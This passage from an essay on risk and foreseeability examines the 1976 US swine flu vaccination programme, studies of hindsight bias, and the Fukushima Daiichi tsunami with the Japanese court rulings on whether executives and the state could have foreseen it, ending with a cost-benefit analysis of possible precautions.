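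The timing also seemed right for a pandemic. That same week Edwin Kilbourne, one of the country's most respected influenza specialists, had warned in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every eleven years, in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and that the next was due in 1979. He admitted that this reading was "perhaps simplistic". Three dates are too few to establish a cycle, and *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* does not count 1946 as a pandemic.

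Over the next four weeks the army, state officials and the World Health Organization looked for the virus elsewhere and found no other human outbreak. At Fort Dix, 13 men had fallen ill, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 had caught the virus. In *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, Richard Krause, who had just become director of the federal institute for infectious diseases, puts the number at about 200 and says the illness was mostly mild. The single death gives a death rate of 8 per cent among the 13 patients but only 0.2 to 0.5 per cent among the 200 to 500 infected men. The government's advisers still worried about one death in a dozen.

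### How a small chance became a certainty

On March 10 the CDC's outside advisers on vaccines met in Atlanta. Kilbourne, who attended as a guest, thought a pandemic very likely. Most of the others later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance between 2 and 20 per cent. Nobody mentioned a number at the meeting, because they regarded their estimates as personal judgements, not scientific facts. They therefore never discovered how widely their estimates differed. They agreed that manufacturers should produce the vaccine and that the CDC should plan how to give it.

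The danger then grew as the message travelled up through the government:

| Date | Source | Chance of a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| March 10 | Most advisers, privately | 2 to 20 per cent |
| March 13 | Memorandum by David Sencer, director of the CDC | "Strong possibility" |
| March 15 | A health official, answering a question from David Mathews, Califano's predecessor | "Unknown" |
| March 15 | Mathews, writing to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |

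Mathews had combined two uncertainties, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg suspect that some advisers had the same figure in mind for each. If so, and if the two were independent, estimates of 2 to 20 per cent for each would put the chance of another 1918 between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 25. Mathews later explained that "unknown" had to mean more than zero. He thought no politician could tell voters after a catastrophe that he had done nothing because the chance was only 2 or 5 per cent.

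One adviser, Russell Alexander of the University of Washington, wanted to separate making the vaccine from using it. He asked what evidence would lead the government to stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and store the doses instead, but nobody answered. Sencer's staff had already rejected storage, because a vaccine takes two weeks to produce immunity, while influenza makes people ill within days and air travellers could carry it across the country before the vaccine took effect. In his memorandum, Sencer therefore presented production and mass vaccination as a single decision, to be made within two weeks so that manufacturers could order the eggs in which they grow vaccine. One of President Gerald Ford's aides called the memorandum "a gun to our head", thinking it was bound to leak if Ford refused.

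On March 24 Ford met experts including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival inventors of the two polio vaccines, but not Alexander. Ford asked for a show of hands, and everyone supported the programme. He asked for objections, heard none, and offered to listen to any doubts privately in the Oval Office. One of the experts later regretted keeping quiet. Ford then went straight to the press room and asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

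### Forty million injections

Disputes over children's doses and over who would be liable for vaccine injuries delayed the first injections until October 1. By December 16 more than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier influenza season. By then doctors had found only one more human case, in Missouri, that they could not trace directly to pigs.

In late November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis, after a swine flu injection. Denton Peterson, a state immunisation officer, telephoned the CDC, but the doctor he spoke to was not interested in a single case. Peterson found earlier reports of the same complication in the medical literature. Within a week he knew of three more cases, and the CDC began a survey of neurologists. The CDC's data showed a risk of about 1 in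 105,000 among vaccinated people, eleven times higher than among unvaccinated people, and a risk of death of 1 in 2 million. For 40 million vaccinated people, that means about 380 cases and 20 deaths. *Vaccine Hesitancy* gives a similar later estimate of one additional case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

A clinical trial was unlikely to reveal this. Kilbourne mentions one with 3,000 participants in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. At a rate of 1 in 105,000, a trial of that size has about a 97 per cent chance of producing no cases. But the earlier reports existed, and a neurologist in Minnesota had seen the complication during his training, so for the officials in Washington this was another of Aven's unknown knowns.

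Ford agreed to suspend the programme on December 16. Five days later the *New York Times* published an article titled "Swine Flu Fiasco", and in February 1977 Califano removed Sencer from his post. The programme formally ended in March. Neustadt and Fineberg thought that the CDC had lost much of its reputation for being above suspicion, and that people would accuse it of crying wolf when it next proposed a new preventive measure.

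### What to call it

In March 1976 an influenza pandemic of some kind was a white swan, since three had already occurred that century, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning*. A pandemic of the Fort Dix virus was a grey swan, since specialists knew it was possible but could only guess how probable it was, although Sencer's memorandum made it sound like a grey rhino.

A year later no pandemic had come, so there was no event to classify, and people called the programme a fiasco. The evidence available in March 1976 had not changed, though, so a pandemic of the Fort Dix virus should still have counted as a grey swan. Taleb's footnote counts the failure of a highly expected event as a black swan, which gives an odd result here. If Mathews believed his own note, the absence of a pandemic met at least the rarity condition for him, while an adviser who had privately put the chance of a pandemic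 at 2 per cent saw what he expected.

The Fort Dix virus would look out of place on a list of grey rhinos, partly because the government did not neglect it. But if Ford had refused to act, the virus would still have disappeared, and probably only specialists would remember the warning. People remember a neglected danger mainly when it arrives. Most of the examples Wucker uses to explain her idea, such as Argentina's default, Kodak and COVID-19, are dangers that had already done their damage. Her list of June 2016 is a better test of the concept because some of the dangers on it might not materialise.

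An invented example shows how misleading such a selection can be. Suppose that a government receives 200 equally urgent warnings over several decades and ignores them all, and that 10 come true. After each of the 10 disasters, an inquiry finds a memo by somebody who had foreseen it. The inquiries show that a warning came before every disaster, but a minister who receives a new warning needs to know how often warnings come true, which in this example is one time in twenty. The inquiries can't show that, because nobody holds one into the other 190 warnings. Califano did commission an inquiry into swine flu, but only because the government's response had itself caused trouble.

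### What people remember having expected

Even people who gave or received a warning may misremember how likely they had thought the disaster was. The American psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this hindsight bias in 1975, in a paper that a medical journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). In one experiment, described in GreaterWrong's *Hindsight bias*, five groups of students read about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. They estimated the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Four of the groups were each told that a different outcome had happened, and the fifth was told nothing. Students told that the British had won put the chance of that outcome at about 57 per cent on average, against about 34 per cent in the uninformed group.

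People who were told an outcome judged it more likely in hindsight, whether or not the report was true. In two further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, or to estimate what others had thought without knowing it. In both cases they overestimated how likely the outcome had seemed, and they were largely unaware of the effect. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), he warned that people who see no surprises in the past could, in the extreme, face a future full of them.

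Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second of Fischhoff's experiments with 890 participants. Knowing the outcome raised estimates by an average of 0.60 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 73 per cent of the informed participants gave a higher figure than the average uninformed one. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in a register of replication studies, records that the team also tested predictions about future events with 608 people and found a smaller effect of 0.40. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* also lists two failures to reproduce Fischhoff's result, from 2024 and 2025. Chen and colleagues' study is strong evidence that the bias exists, but the failures are a reason not to assume that everyone has it to the same degree.

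Research on COVID-19 has had mixed results. In *Hindsight Bias and COVID-19*, Giroux, Derksen and colleagues (2022) asked Canadians and Americans in the summer of 2020 to predict the number of cases and deaths in six countries. About two months later, they told the participants the current figures and asked them to recall their predictions. The 175 people in the analysis remembered their predictions as more accurate than they had been. In a second experiment, with 754 people, participants who knew the figures also overestimated how accurate the predictions of someone like them would have been two months earlier.

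But the participants did not claim to have seen the pandemic coming. On a scale from −3.5 (unforeseeable) to +3.5 (foreseeable), the average rating in the first experiment was −1.21 in the summer and −1.04 two months later. In the second experiment, the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. Giroux and colleagues had expected something like this, reasoning that people who suffer from an event may prefer to believe they could not be blamed for failing to foresee it. The evidence is limited because everyone gave their first rating after the pandemic had begun, and because a programming error left the first experiment without control questions for which participants received no figures.

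Hindsight can also make a government look worse than it was. *Hindsight bias causally decreases trust in government* reports a study of 778 Americans in March and April 2020. In April they remembered having supported stricter measures in March than they actually had, and this mistake lowered their trust in the government. Memory can therefore mislead both sides of the argument, since a critic may remember a danger as obvious while the person they blame may sincerely remember that nobody could have foreseen it.

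The advisers' figures of 2 to 20 per cent have the same weakness. The advisers gave these figures to Neustadt and Fineberg after the pandemic had failed to come, when hindsight bias would tend to lower them. We can't check whether it did, because nobody wrote the numbers down in March 1976.

### A test of foreseeability

It is reasonable to call an event foreseeable if somebody warned of it and the warning meets four requirements:

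1. There is a record of it with a date before the event.
2. It was detailed enough to turn out wrong.
3. It still deserved attention after a count of the same source's false alarms.
4. It gave a case for action on the odds as they stood at the time.

A warning is easier to judge afterwards if it was dated, so that no one has to rely on memory, and detailed enough to check against what happened. Sencer's memorandum was dated and named a virus, a country and an influenza season, but it turned out wrong. The exercises that preceded COVID-19 were also dated and fairly detailed, whereas Taleb's sentence about a strange virus was dated but not detailed.

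Counting false alarms corrects for the 190 forgotten warnings, but the rules for what counts as a pandemic have to be fixed beforehand. Late in 1977 another strain, called Russian flu, spread around the world, mostly among young people. Kilbourne could claim this as the pandemic he had expected by 1979, though *Pandemic Influenza Planning* does not count it as one. There was a similar dispute over the 2009 swine flu pandemic. According to Inside Story, an Australian magazine, two Canadian doctors complained that the World Health Organization had dropped severity from its definition of a pandemic shortly before that virus appeared. They argued that the outbreak would not have qualified under the old definition.

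A raw count of false alarms can also be unfair to a careful forecaster. Someone who warns of a 5 per cent chance should see nothing happen 19 times out of 20, but if she never states the 5 per cent, her record looks the same as that of an alarmist who was certain every time. The advisers of 1976 would have been much easier to judge if they had given their estimates at the meeting.

By this test, a pandemic of the Fort Dix virus that winter would have been only partly foreseeable. The warning was dated and specific, but it relied on theories that specialists had checked against only two or three pandemics. Whether the warning also justified action depends on what the government could have done in response.

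### When a false alarm is still the right decision

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues found that 692 participants rated the same decision more favourably if it had ended well. Ford's programme ended badly, but that doesn't show he was wrong to start it. In the invented example, suppose responding to a warning costs $10 million and prevents a $1 billion loss if the danger is real. Responding to all 200 warnings would cost $2 billion and prevent $10 billion in losses, even though 95 per cent of the alarms would be false.

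In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and his colleague Donald Millar argued that if the virus had spread, the vaccine's protection would have far outweighed the small risk of paralysis. A rough calculation supports them. Vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have caused about 107 deaths at the rate the CDC later measured. Suppose a moderate pandemic would have killed 50,000 people and the vaccine would have saved half of them. At a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic, the lowest figure that most advisers had in mind, vaccination would have prevented 500 pandemic deaths on average. It would have caused more deaths than it prevented only if the chance was below about 0.4 per cent. By December, after ten months with no outbreak anywhere, the chance may well have been that low, so Ford could have been right both to prepare in March and to stop in December.

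This calculation compares vaccinating everyone with doing nothing, but Alexander had suggested a third option, which was to make the vaccine and wait for another outbreak before using it. Thirty years later, Kilbourne still defended immediate vaccination as the best conclusion from the science of the time. The campaign's pace gives his view some support, because vaccinating 40 million people took eleven weeks, and vaccinating the whole country at that rate would have taken more than a year. Alexander had expected vaccination to go much faster once influenza was visibly spreading from city to city, which is plausible but untested.

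The case for producing the vaccine was much stronger than the case for using it. The government had to order it in March because of the egg supply, but could have waited until the autumn to decide whether to inject anybody. Neustadt and Fineberg criticise the government for deciding more than it needed to and for not agreeing on what evidence would make it reconsider. By October nobody had found another outbreak for eight months, and officials reviewing the programme would have had to explain why healthy young adults still needed the injection.

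The calculation also leaves out the damage to the CDC's reputation, which could lead to deaths if people ignored its next warning. Neustadt and Fineberg thought much of this damage was avoidable. Sencer had concentrated on the worst case and presented it as forcefully as he could. They argued that the agency would have kept more credibility if he had explained the uncertainties and compared the likelihoods, so that Ford and the public knew from the start that a pandemic was unlikely.

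## Fukushima: does calling a disaster unforeseeable excuse inaction?

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant on Japan's Pacific coast, and three of its reactors melted down. Officials had warned in 2002 of large tsunamis off that coast, and in 2008 the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had received a calculation of how high one might be. Unlike President Ford in 1976, TEPCO's executives chose to wait for better evidence. After the disaster, they said nobody could have foreseen such a wave. Japanese courts spent more than a decade deciding whether that was true and whether it excused them.

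The magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the running reactors shut down automatically. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so the cooling pumps needed another source of power. The emergency generators stood on the ground floors and in the basements of buildings 10 metres above sea level. According to the Supreme Court of Japan (2022), which ruled on whether the state was liable, the tsunami flooded the area around those buildings to a depth of up to 5.5 metres. The flooding disabled the generators, the fuel overheated, and hydrogen explosions wrecked the reactor buildings.

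### What TEPCO knew

The oldest evidence was the Jogan tsunami of 869, which crossed the Sendai plain north of the plant. A chronicle of the time recorded about a thousand drowned, and geologists later found sand that the water had left far inland. The seismologist Kenji Satake used such deposits to model the earthquake. TEPCO applied his model to the plant and calculated waves of about 9 metres, slightly lower than the site. The Tokyo District Court accepted this evidence in 2022 as a reliable basis for precautions. But in January 2024, according to Japan's Ministry of Justice, the Tokyo High Court held that nobody could have foreseen from an earthquake of Jogan's size that a tsunami would rise above the site.

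The second piece of evidence came from the Earthquake Research Committee, a government panel. In July 2002 it assessed the risk of "tsunami earthquakes", in which a fault slips slowly, so people feel little shaking but a large wave follows. It counted three along the Japan Trench since the seventeenth century, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. None had begun off Fukushima, but the committee treated the whole trench from Sanriku in the north to Boso, near Tokyo, as one zone where the next could strike anywhere, because the plates meet in a similar way along all of it.

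The committee's probabilities follow from that count. If earthquakes occur at random at a constant rate of *λ* a year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is

P = 1 − e^(−*λt*)

Three events in about 400 years give *λ* = 0.0075 a year, so the chance is about 20 per cent over 30 years and 31 per cent over 50. The committee published figures of around 20 and 30 per cent. For the part of the trench off Fukushima alone, it estimated the chance at 6 per cent in 30 years, or roughly 1 in 500 a year.

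The Tokyo High Court later found that the Cabinet Office's disaster-prevention staff would have preferred the committee not to publish its assessment. They objected that three earthquakes were very little data and that the committee could not be sure an area with no recorded tsunami earthquake would ever have one. They thought governments should debate carefully before investing heavily on that basis. The committee added a sentence about the limits of its data. In March 2003 it graded the reliability of its work on this zone as C, or "slightly low", for both the location and the probability of the next earthquake. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published a method in February 2002 that assumed no tsunami source in the trench off Fukushima.

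In 2006, regulators told TEPCO and other nuclear operators to check their plants against new guidelines, which required protection against any tsunami that could reasonably be expected during a plant's lifetime, even an extremely rare one. A TEPCO affiliate modelled an earthquake like that of 1896 in the waters off Fukushima, which the committee's assessment treated as possible, and varied the details of the fault to find the worst case. It reported in spring 2008 that the wave could reach 15.7 metres at the southern edge of the site. When TEPCO got permission to build the plant, the highest tsunami it had planned for was 3.1 metres.

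On June 10, 2008, TEPCO's civil engineers spent more than an hour and a half explaining this to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division. The figure astonished everyone from outside their group. To keep the water out with a wall alone, TEPCO would have had to build one about 10 metres high on ground already 10 metres above the sea. The engineers told Muto that they had no clear scientific reason for placing the 1896 earthquake off Fukushima, but that they could not rule it out, and that the experts who would review the plant's safety wanted them to consider it. In July Muto decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the question and to build whatever the society found necessary, but TEPCO built nothing in the meantime.

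In 2004 the affiliated company had produced a much more reassuring estimate. It gave equal weight to the committee's view and the opposing one, and put the annual chance of a 10-metre wave at one of the reactors slightly below 1 in 100,000. Muto's papers in June 2008 contained a similar graph for another reactor. The High Court pointed out that the method behind these estimates was still experimental. The committee's estimate of 1 in 500 cannot simply replace them, because it is the chance of an earthquake, and not every such earthquake would flood the plant. But anyone trying to judge the risk could find official or semi-official figures that differed by a factor of about 200.

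### Beyond expectation or man-made

TEPCO called the tsunami *sōteigai*, a Japanese word for something outside what one has assumed. This was correct in a narrow sense, because the company had not adopted the 15.7-metre wave as an assumption. But a company chooses its assumptions, and if engineers calculate a wave and executives decide not to plan for it yet, it will be outside those assumptions even if there was reason to expect it.

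Japan's parliament set up an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who wrote in NAIIC's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* that the accident "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". In a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *Report*, the commission called it "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the commission described the relationship between TEPCO and its regulator as "regulatory capture", in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to supervise.

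The commission traced the root causes to organisations and rules rather than to anyone's competence. Kurokawa blamed habits such as reluctance to question authority, and thought that other Japanese people in the same posts might well have done the same. The remark is hard to test and may be unfair to TEPCO's own engineers, who did question the company's plans. It also shows that calling a disaster foreseeable is different from saying it was somebody's fault. If anyone in Muto's position would have waited, the commission's finding is a reason to change the position, and blaming Muto would achieve little.

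### What the courts meant by foreseeable

Former residents sued the state for failing to order TEPCO to protect the plant. The Sendai High Court agreed, finding that by the end of 2002 the responsible minister could have foreseen a tsunami higher than the site. On June 17, 2022, the Supreme Court overturned this ruling without deciding what the minister could have foreseen. The majority reasoned that if he had given the order, TEPCO would probably have built a seawall against the calculated wave, with most of its protection on the southeast, because the calculated wave stayed below the level of the site on the east. The real tsunami came over both sides and was twice as deep around the buildings as calculated, so the majority concluded that a similar accident could well have happened anyway. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, an anti-nuclear group, complained in *Supreme Court Ruling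 Rejects National Government Responsibility for Fukushima Evacuees* that the judges had avoided the main issue.

Justice Koichi Kusano supported the majority with a thought experiment. He asked what would have happened if the tsunami had been only as large as the one TEPCO had calculated and nobody had built any defences. The earthquake would have shaken the plant only mildly, so the grid connection would probably have survived. Shallower flooding would have spared much of the electrical equipment, and the reactors would probably not have melted. The defences that people had reason to build could not have stopped the larger wave that came. Kusano admitted that his result depended partly on luck. For example, one reactor happened to be drawing its power from a neighbour that day because of construction work.

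Justice Mamoru Miura dissented. He thought the minister could have recognised the danger by about July 2003, after a year to study the assessment, because the law required protection even against extremely rare disasters. In his view, scientific uncertainty did not justify waiting, since officials were supposed to allow for it by erring on the side of safety. He argued that TEPCO should have protected the eastern side too, and that it could have made the rooms containing the emergency power equipment watertight long before it finished a seawall. Justice Hiroyuki Kanno, on the majority side, replied that the idea came from hindsight, because no expert seemed to have seriously proposed such additional defences before the accident.

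Miura's argument about the eastern side is stronger than the majority's. The calculated wave there was 9.3 metres high in front of the four reactors, only 70 centimetres below the ground level of 10 metres. TEPCO's engineers had obtained the figure by assuming that an earthquake like the one in 1896 would strike where none like it had ever been recorded. They had looked for the worst case within their model, as the majority stressed, but they could not know that the model was accurate to within 70 centimetres. The evidence of what people did before 2011 also supports Miura on waterproofing, as a second case soon showed.

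In that case, 48 TEPCO shareholders sued former executives, demanding that they compensate the company. On July 13, 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered four of the executives, including Muto and the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, to pay 13.321 trillion yen, or $97 billion according to Fortune (2022). The sum consisted of 7.08 trillion yen for compensating victims, 4.62 trillion for decontamination and 1.62 trillion for decommissioning the plant and treating its water. The judges found that a fifth executive had also failed in his duty but had taken up his post too late to prevent the accident.

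The shareholders' lawyer, Kaido (2022), quotes long passages of the ruling in *The TEPCO Shareholders’ Lawsuit*. The District Court considered a danger foreseeable if credible experts had identified it. The government had created the committee to evaluate earthquakes, and its members included many of the country's leading researchers, so TEPCO could not treat their conclusion as one scientist's guess. The judges accepted that it was not wholly unreasonable of Muto to ask for a further study, although they could not dispel the suspicion that he was playing for time. But they did not accept running the reactors for years without any protection while he waited. Other nuclear sites, including Tokai Daini, had installed waterproofing before the accident, and the judges thought TEPCO could have finished the same work in time. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’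 inaction* (2022) conveys their tone.

The criminal courts applied a much stricter standard. Katsumata, Muto and Ichiro Takekuro, Muto's superior, stood trial for negligence over injuries in the explosions and the deaths of 44 people during or after evacuation. Katsumata died in October 2024, and on March 5, 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro. The judges wrote that it was not unreasonable to hold that the 2002 assessment had failed to show a "realistic possibility" of a tsunami above the site. They mentioned the assessment's lack of positive evidence, its low reliability grade and the failure of other public bodies to adopt it fully. Their finding was narrower than the one Newsday reported, that a tsunami of that size was unforeseeable.

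The possibility had to be "realistic" because the lawyers acting as prosecutors argued that the executives should have shut the plant down until it had a seawall. They did not claim that TEPCO could have completed one in time. The lower court had reasoned that stronger measures require stronger foresight, and stopping the reactors was a very strong measure for a company with a legal duty to supply electricity. TEPCO's two Fukushima plants produced about 23 per cent of the electricity its region used. Masahide Maeda (2025), an emeritus professor of law at Tokyo Metropolitan University, considered the acquittal an expected application of existing negligence law.

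Kusano again wrote separately, and this time he was much less favourable to TEPCO. He thought that the company had been obliged to give the regulators its 15.7-metre figure promptly. It waited more than two years and ten months, until March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami. If it had reported the figure in 2008, the state might have ordered it to meet the safety standards. Each reactor would then have had to stay shut after its next regular inspection, at most 13 months later, so all of them might have been shut down and cooled before the tsunami struck. The court could not convict the executives of failing to report the figure because nobody had charged them with it.

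On June 6, 2025, the Tokyo High Court overturned the shareholders' award. It weighed the enormous damage of a nuclear accident against the duty to supply electricity, and asked whether a tsunami was foreseeable enough to oblige directors to act. According to Nuclear Engineering International (2025), the presiding judge said that TEPCO should have respected the assessment but that it was not enough to justify building defences quickly. MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reports that the judges found "pressing data" lacking. Greens Japan, a small political party that protested against the ruling, quotes the judges as saying that the executives should still bear a great social responsibility. The shareholders announced an appeal.

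| Ruling | What "foreseeable" meant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, June 2022 (state's liability) | The majority left this open and decided on causation | State not liable |
| Tokyo District Court, July 2022 (shareholders) | Credible experts had identified the danger, even if it was remote | Four executives to pay 13.321 trillion yen |
| Supreme Court, March 2025 (criminal) | A "realistic possibility", strong enough to require shutting the plant | Acquittals final |
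| Tokyo High Court, June 2025 (shareholders' appeal) | Evidence strong enough to oblige directors to build defences quickly | Award overturned |

The judges had largely the same documents and disagreed mainly about how much evidence it takes to create a duty. None of the four rulings treats a wave higher than the site as unimaginable. TEPCO's engineers had calculated the height of such a wave to three decimal places. For them it was a grey swan, a known possibility whose probability they could estimate only very roughly. The magnitude 9.0 earthquake was less expected in Japan, where nobody had recorded one as large, although three larger ones had struck elsewhere.

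The Supreme Court's argument about the seawall depends on how narrowly one describes the danger. If the danger is "a wave of 15.7 metres from the southeast", the natural precaution is a wall on the southeast, which would have failed. But the danger can also be described as "seawater reaches the generators", and then the precaution is to seal the rooms or put a spare generator on the hill behind the plant. This broader description was available before the disaster, because anyone who read the 2008 calculation could see that the water would reach the generator buildings.

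### When ignorance is an excuse

The case for the excuse rests on the almost undisputed principle that people cannot be obliged to prevent what they could not have known about. Talbert (2013), in *Unwitting Wrongdoers and the Role of Moral Disagreement in Blame*, quotes the philosopher Holly Smith, who called ignorance of what one is doing the "pre-eminent example" of an excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* illustrates the principle with a man who presses what he takes to be a light switch but starts a treadmill, making the woman standing on it fall. It would be unfair to blame him if he had no reason to suspect this would happen.

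But his ignorance may be his fault, for instance if he ignored a label on the switch. Smith (1983) called this "culpable ignorance". Her cases combine a "benighting act", in which someone wrongly fails to learn something or loses the chance to learn it, with a later act that does harm because of what they don't know. For example, a doctor stops reading medical journals and then prescribes a treatment that has turned out to be dangerous. Smith distinguished three views about the second act. On the conservative view culpable ignorance is no excuse, and on the moderate view it is a partial one. On the liberal view it is a full excuse, so we may blame the doctor for not reading the journals but not for the injury.

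The choice between these views matters greatly to a company that runs a dangerous plant. On the liberal view, its executives can be blamed only for poor research, however many people are hurt. This has some appeal, because two doctors may neglect their reading equally and only one may have the bad luck to see a patient whom the treatment harms. But if no one checked on research until after an accident, neglecting it would carry little penalty under this view.

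A blog post, *Negligence and Culpable Ignorance* (2009), distinguishes failing to look for evidence earlier from having the evidence when acting but failing to appreciate what it means. Muto's case is closer to the second. He had the calculation, since his engineers had spent an afternoon on it, but he doubted the assumption behind it. Many specialists shared his doubt, and the criminal courts found it understandable. The dispute about the executives is therefore whether they judged the evidence reasonably, and calling the disaster "unforeseeable" obscures this.

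Neil Levy would excuse more people than most philosophers would. Levy (2016), in *Culpable Ignorance*, argues that we may blame people for ignorance only if they passed up a chance to learn more while believing they ought to take it, because otherwise we could not reasonably have expected them to take it. Muto is hard to blame by this standard, because he did arrange for further study. But the standard seems too generous for people in posts like Muto's. We can reasonably expect the head of a nuclear division to investigate tsunami risk even if it does not occur to him that he should, because he accepted that duty with the job. Philip Robichaud, to whom Levy was replying, also thinks culpable ignorance is more common than Levy allows.

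People in Smith's cases usually keep themselves ignorant, but TEPCO kept the regulators ignorant by holding back the 15.7-metre figure until March 2011. This is the hardest part of its conduct to excuse, because the objection holds whether or not the 2002 assessment was right. Reporting a number takes almost no effort, and an executive who doubts it can say so in the same letter. The regulators can plead ignorance of the calculation but not of the assessment, which the government itself had published nearly nine years before the accident.

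Under Japan's law on nuclear damage, an operator is also responsible for compensating victims even when it is not to blame. If no one could have foreseen the tsunami, that would have protected TEPCO's executives, but the company would still have owed compensation. By 2022 the state had provided about 10 trillion yen to support TEPCO.

### The label as a pretext

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, an engineer at Stanford University, wrote in *On “Black Swans” and “Perfect Storms”* (2012) that government and industry had used both metaphors as excuses for waiting until an accident happened. She also thought people used the terms too freely after disasters to excuse poor planning, according to Quality Digest's *Black Swans, Perfect Storms* (2012), a version of Stanford's press article. She thinks the two terms describe different kinds of uncertainty. A black swan comes from a lack of knowledge, which research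 can reduce. A perfect storm is a rare combination of things that people already understand, such as an earthquake that cuts the power just before a flood reaches the generators. More research will not make the combination less random, but an engineer can estimate how often it will occur.

Her alternative is to analyse the system when there are too few past accidents for statistics. Nobody had statistics on meltdowns caused by tsunamis, but engineers could estimate how often waves of each height would arrive, how likely a given wave was to disable the generators, and how likely the operators were to restore cooling in time. Multiplying these estimates along each possible sequence of events and adding the results gives the chance of a meltdown. TEPCO's 2004 estimate covered only the wave heights, and the High Court found that the full method was not yet ready for practical use. That is a fair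 reason to distrust the final figure, but by studying how a wave would affect the generators, engineers would still have learned, without any statistics, that almost any flood on the site would disable them.

Wucker's charge of "black-swan fatalism" is a version of the same complaint. It fits some officials but not Taleb, whose standard of robustness would require more of a nuclear operator than any of the Japanese rulings did. In his view, "we could not have known how high the wave would be" is a reason for a larger safety margin, and the margin should be larger the less engineers know about tsunamis.

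What happened to some of the equipment at Fukushima supports his view. At the third reactor, a set of batteries on a mezzanine half a floor above the basement stayed dry and kept the cooling running for about 35 hours. The sixth reactor, on ground three metres higher, kept its emergency power. Nobody needed to predict a magnitude 9.0 earthquake to see the value of placing equipment a little higher or further apart.

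Nobody can afford to be robust against everything. A watertight door does not protect a plant from an aircraft crash or a fire, so an operator still needs some idea of what might go wrong, and how likely it is, to decide which precautions to buy. Taleb's advice works best where one precaution covers many causes, as a second source of power does at a nuclear plant.

### The opposite mistake

Calling a disaster a "grey rhino" can lead to the opposite error, which is to treat any earlier warning as proof that the people in charge neglected an obvious danger. Hindsight bias makes this reasoning more persuasive than it should be. The 2002 assessment gave the earthquake it described a 6 per cent chance of occurring off Fukushima within 30 years, so it was not warning TEPCO of a highly probable event.

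Calling the tsunami a grey rhino also overlooks the other dangers competing for the same money. In July 2007 an earthquake had shut down TEPCO's largest nuclear plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on the opposite coast, and the executives heard about tsunamis at meetings that the company held mainly to deal with the consequences of that earthquake. They had just seen what shaking could do to reactors, so the tsunami was not the obvious priority. The Earthquake Research Committee had also graded its assessments of 18 earthquakes by March 2003, and officials who treated each one as an urgent threat would have run out of money quickly. The Cabinet Office's concern about heavy spending on uncertain evidence was legitimate, but it should have asked how much spending was justified instead of wishing that the committee would stay silent.

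People can legitimately revise their estimate of a risk after a disaster. Suppose that in 2008 a seismologist gave odds of nine to one that the yearly chance of a flood higher than the site was 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. A flood in any given year is 100 times as likely if the higher figure is right, so after seeing one she should give odds of about eleven to one in favour of the higher figure. She can use these new odds to protect other plants, but not to show what TEPCO ought to have believed in 2008, before the flood happened.

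Fear of blame may also distort decisions. Hamabe, in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, asks how much liability directors should bear for accidents that are extremely unlikely and extremely damaging. Four retired executives could never have paid 13 trillion yen. A director who faces such a sum may spend too much on whichever danger was most recently in the news, or may prefer not to commission calculations that a court could later read. A duty to report, as Kusano proposed, avoids part of this problem because an executive can fulfil it without predicting earthquakes correctly.

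### What the warning was worth

The criminal courts' principle, that costlier measures require stronger foresight, resembles a rule that the American judge Learned Hand stated in 1947. He proposed that failing to take a precaution is negligent if it costs less than the loss multiplied by its probability. For a precaution that prevents only part of the loss, the most it is worth spending each year is

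*B* = *p* × *L* × *r*

where *p* is the yearly chance of the disaster, *L* is the loss and *r* is the share of the loss that the precaution prevents. Take a loss of 20 trillion yen, which lies between the District Court's 13.3 trillion and the 23.4 trillion that the shareholders later demanded, and a precaution that halves it. If the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 20 billion yen a year and the precaution is worth up to 10 billion. At 1 in 10,000 it is worth 1 billion.

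| Yearly chance | Worth spending per year | Worth spending over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 billion yen | 300 billion yen |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 billion yen | 30 billion yen |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 million yen | 3 billion yen |

Suppose a large seawall costs 100 billion yen, watertight doors with a spare generator on the hill cost 2 billion, and either would halve the loss for 30 years. These prices are invented, but the comparison does not depend much on the exact amounts. The wall is worth building only if the yearly chance is close to 1 in 1,000. The doors and generator are worth buying in every row of the table, including the last, which roughly matches TEPCO's own reassuring estimate of the risk. An executive who thought the 2002 assessment was weak could reasonably have put off the wall, but not the doors and generator.

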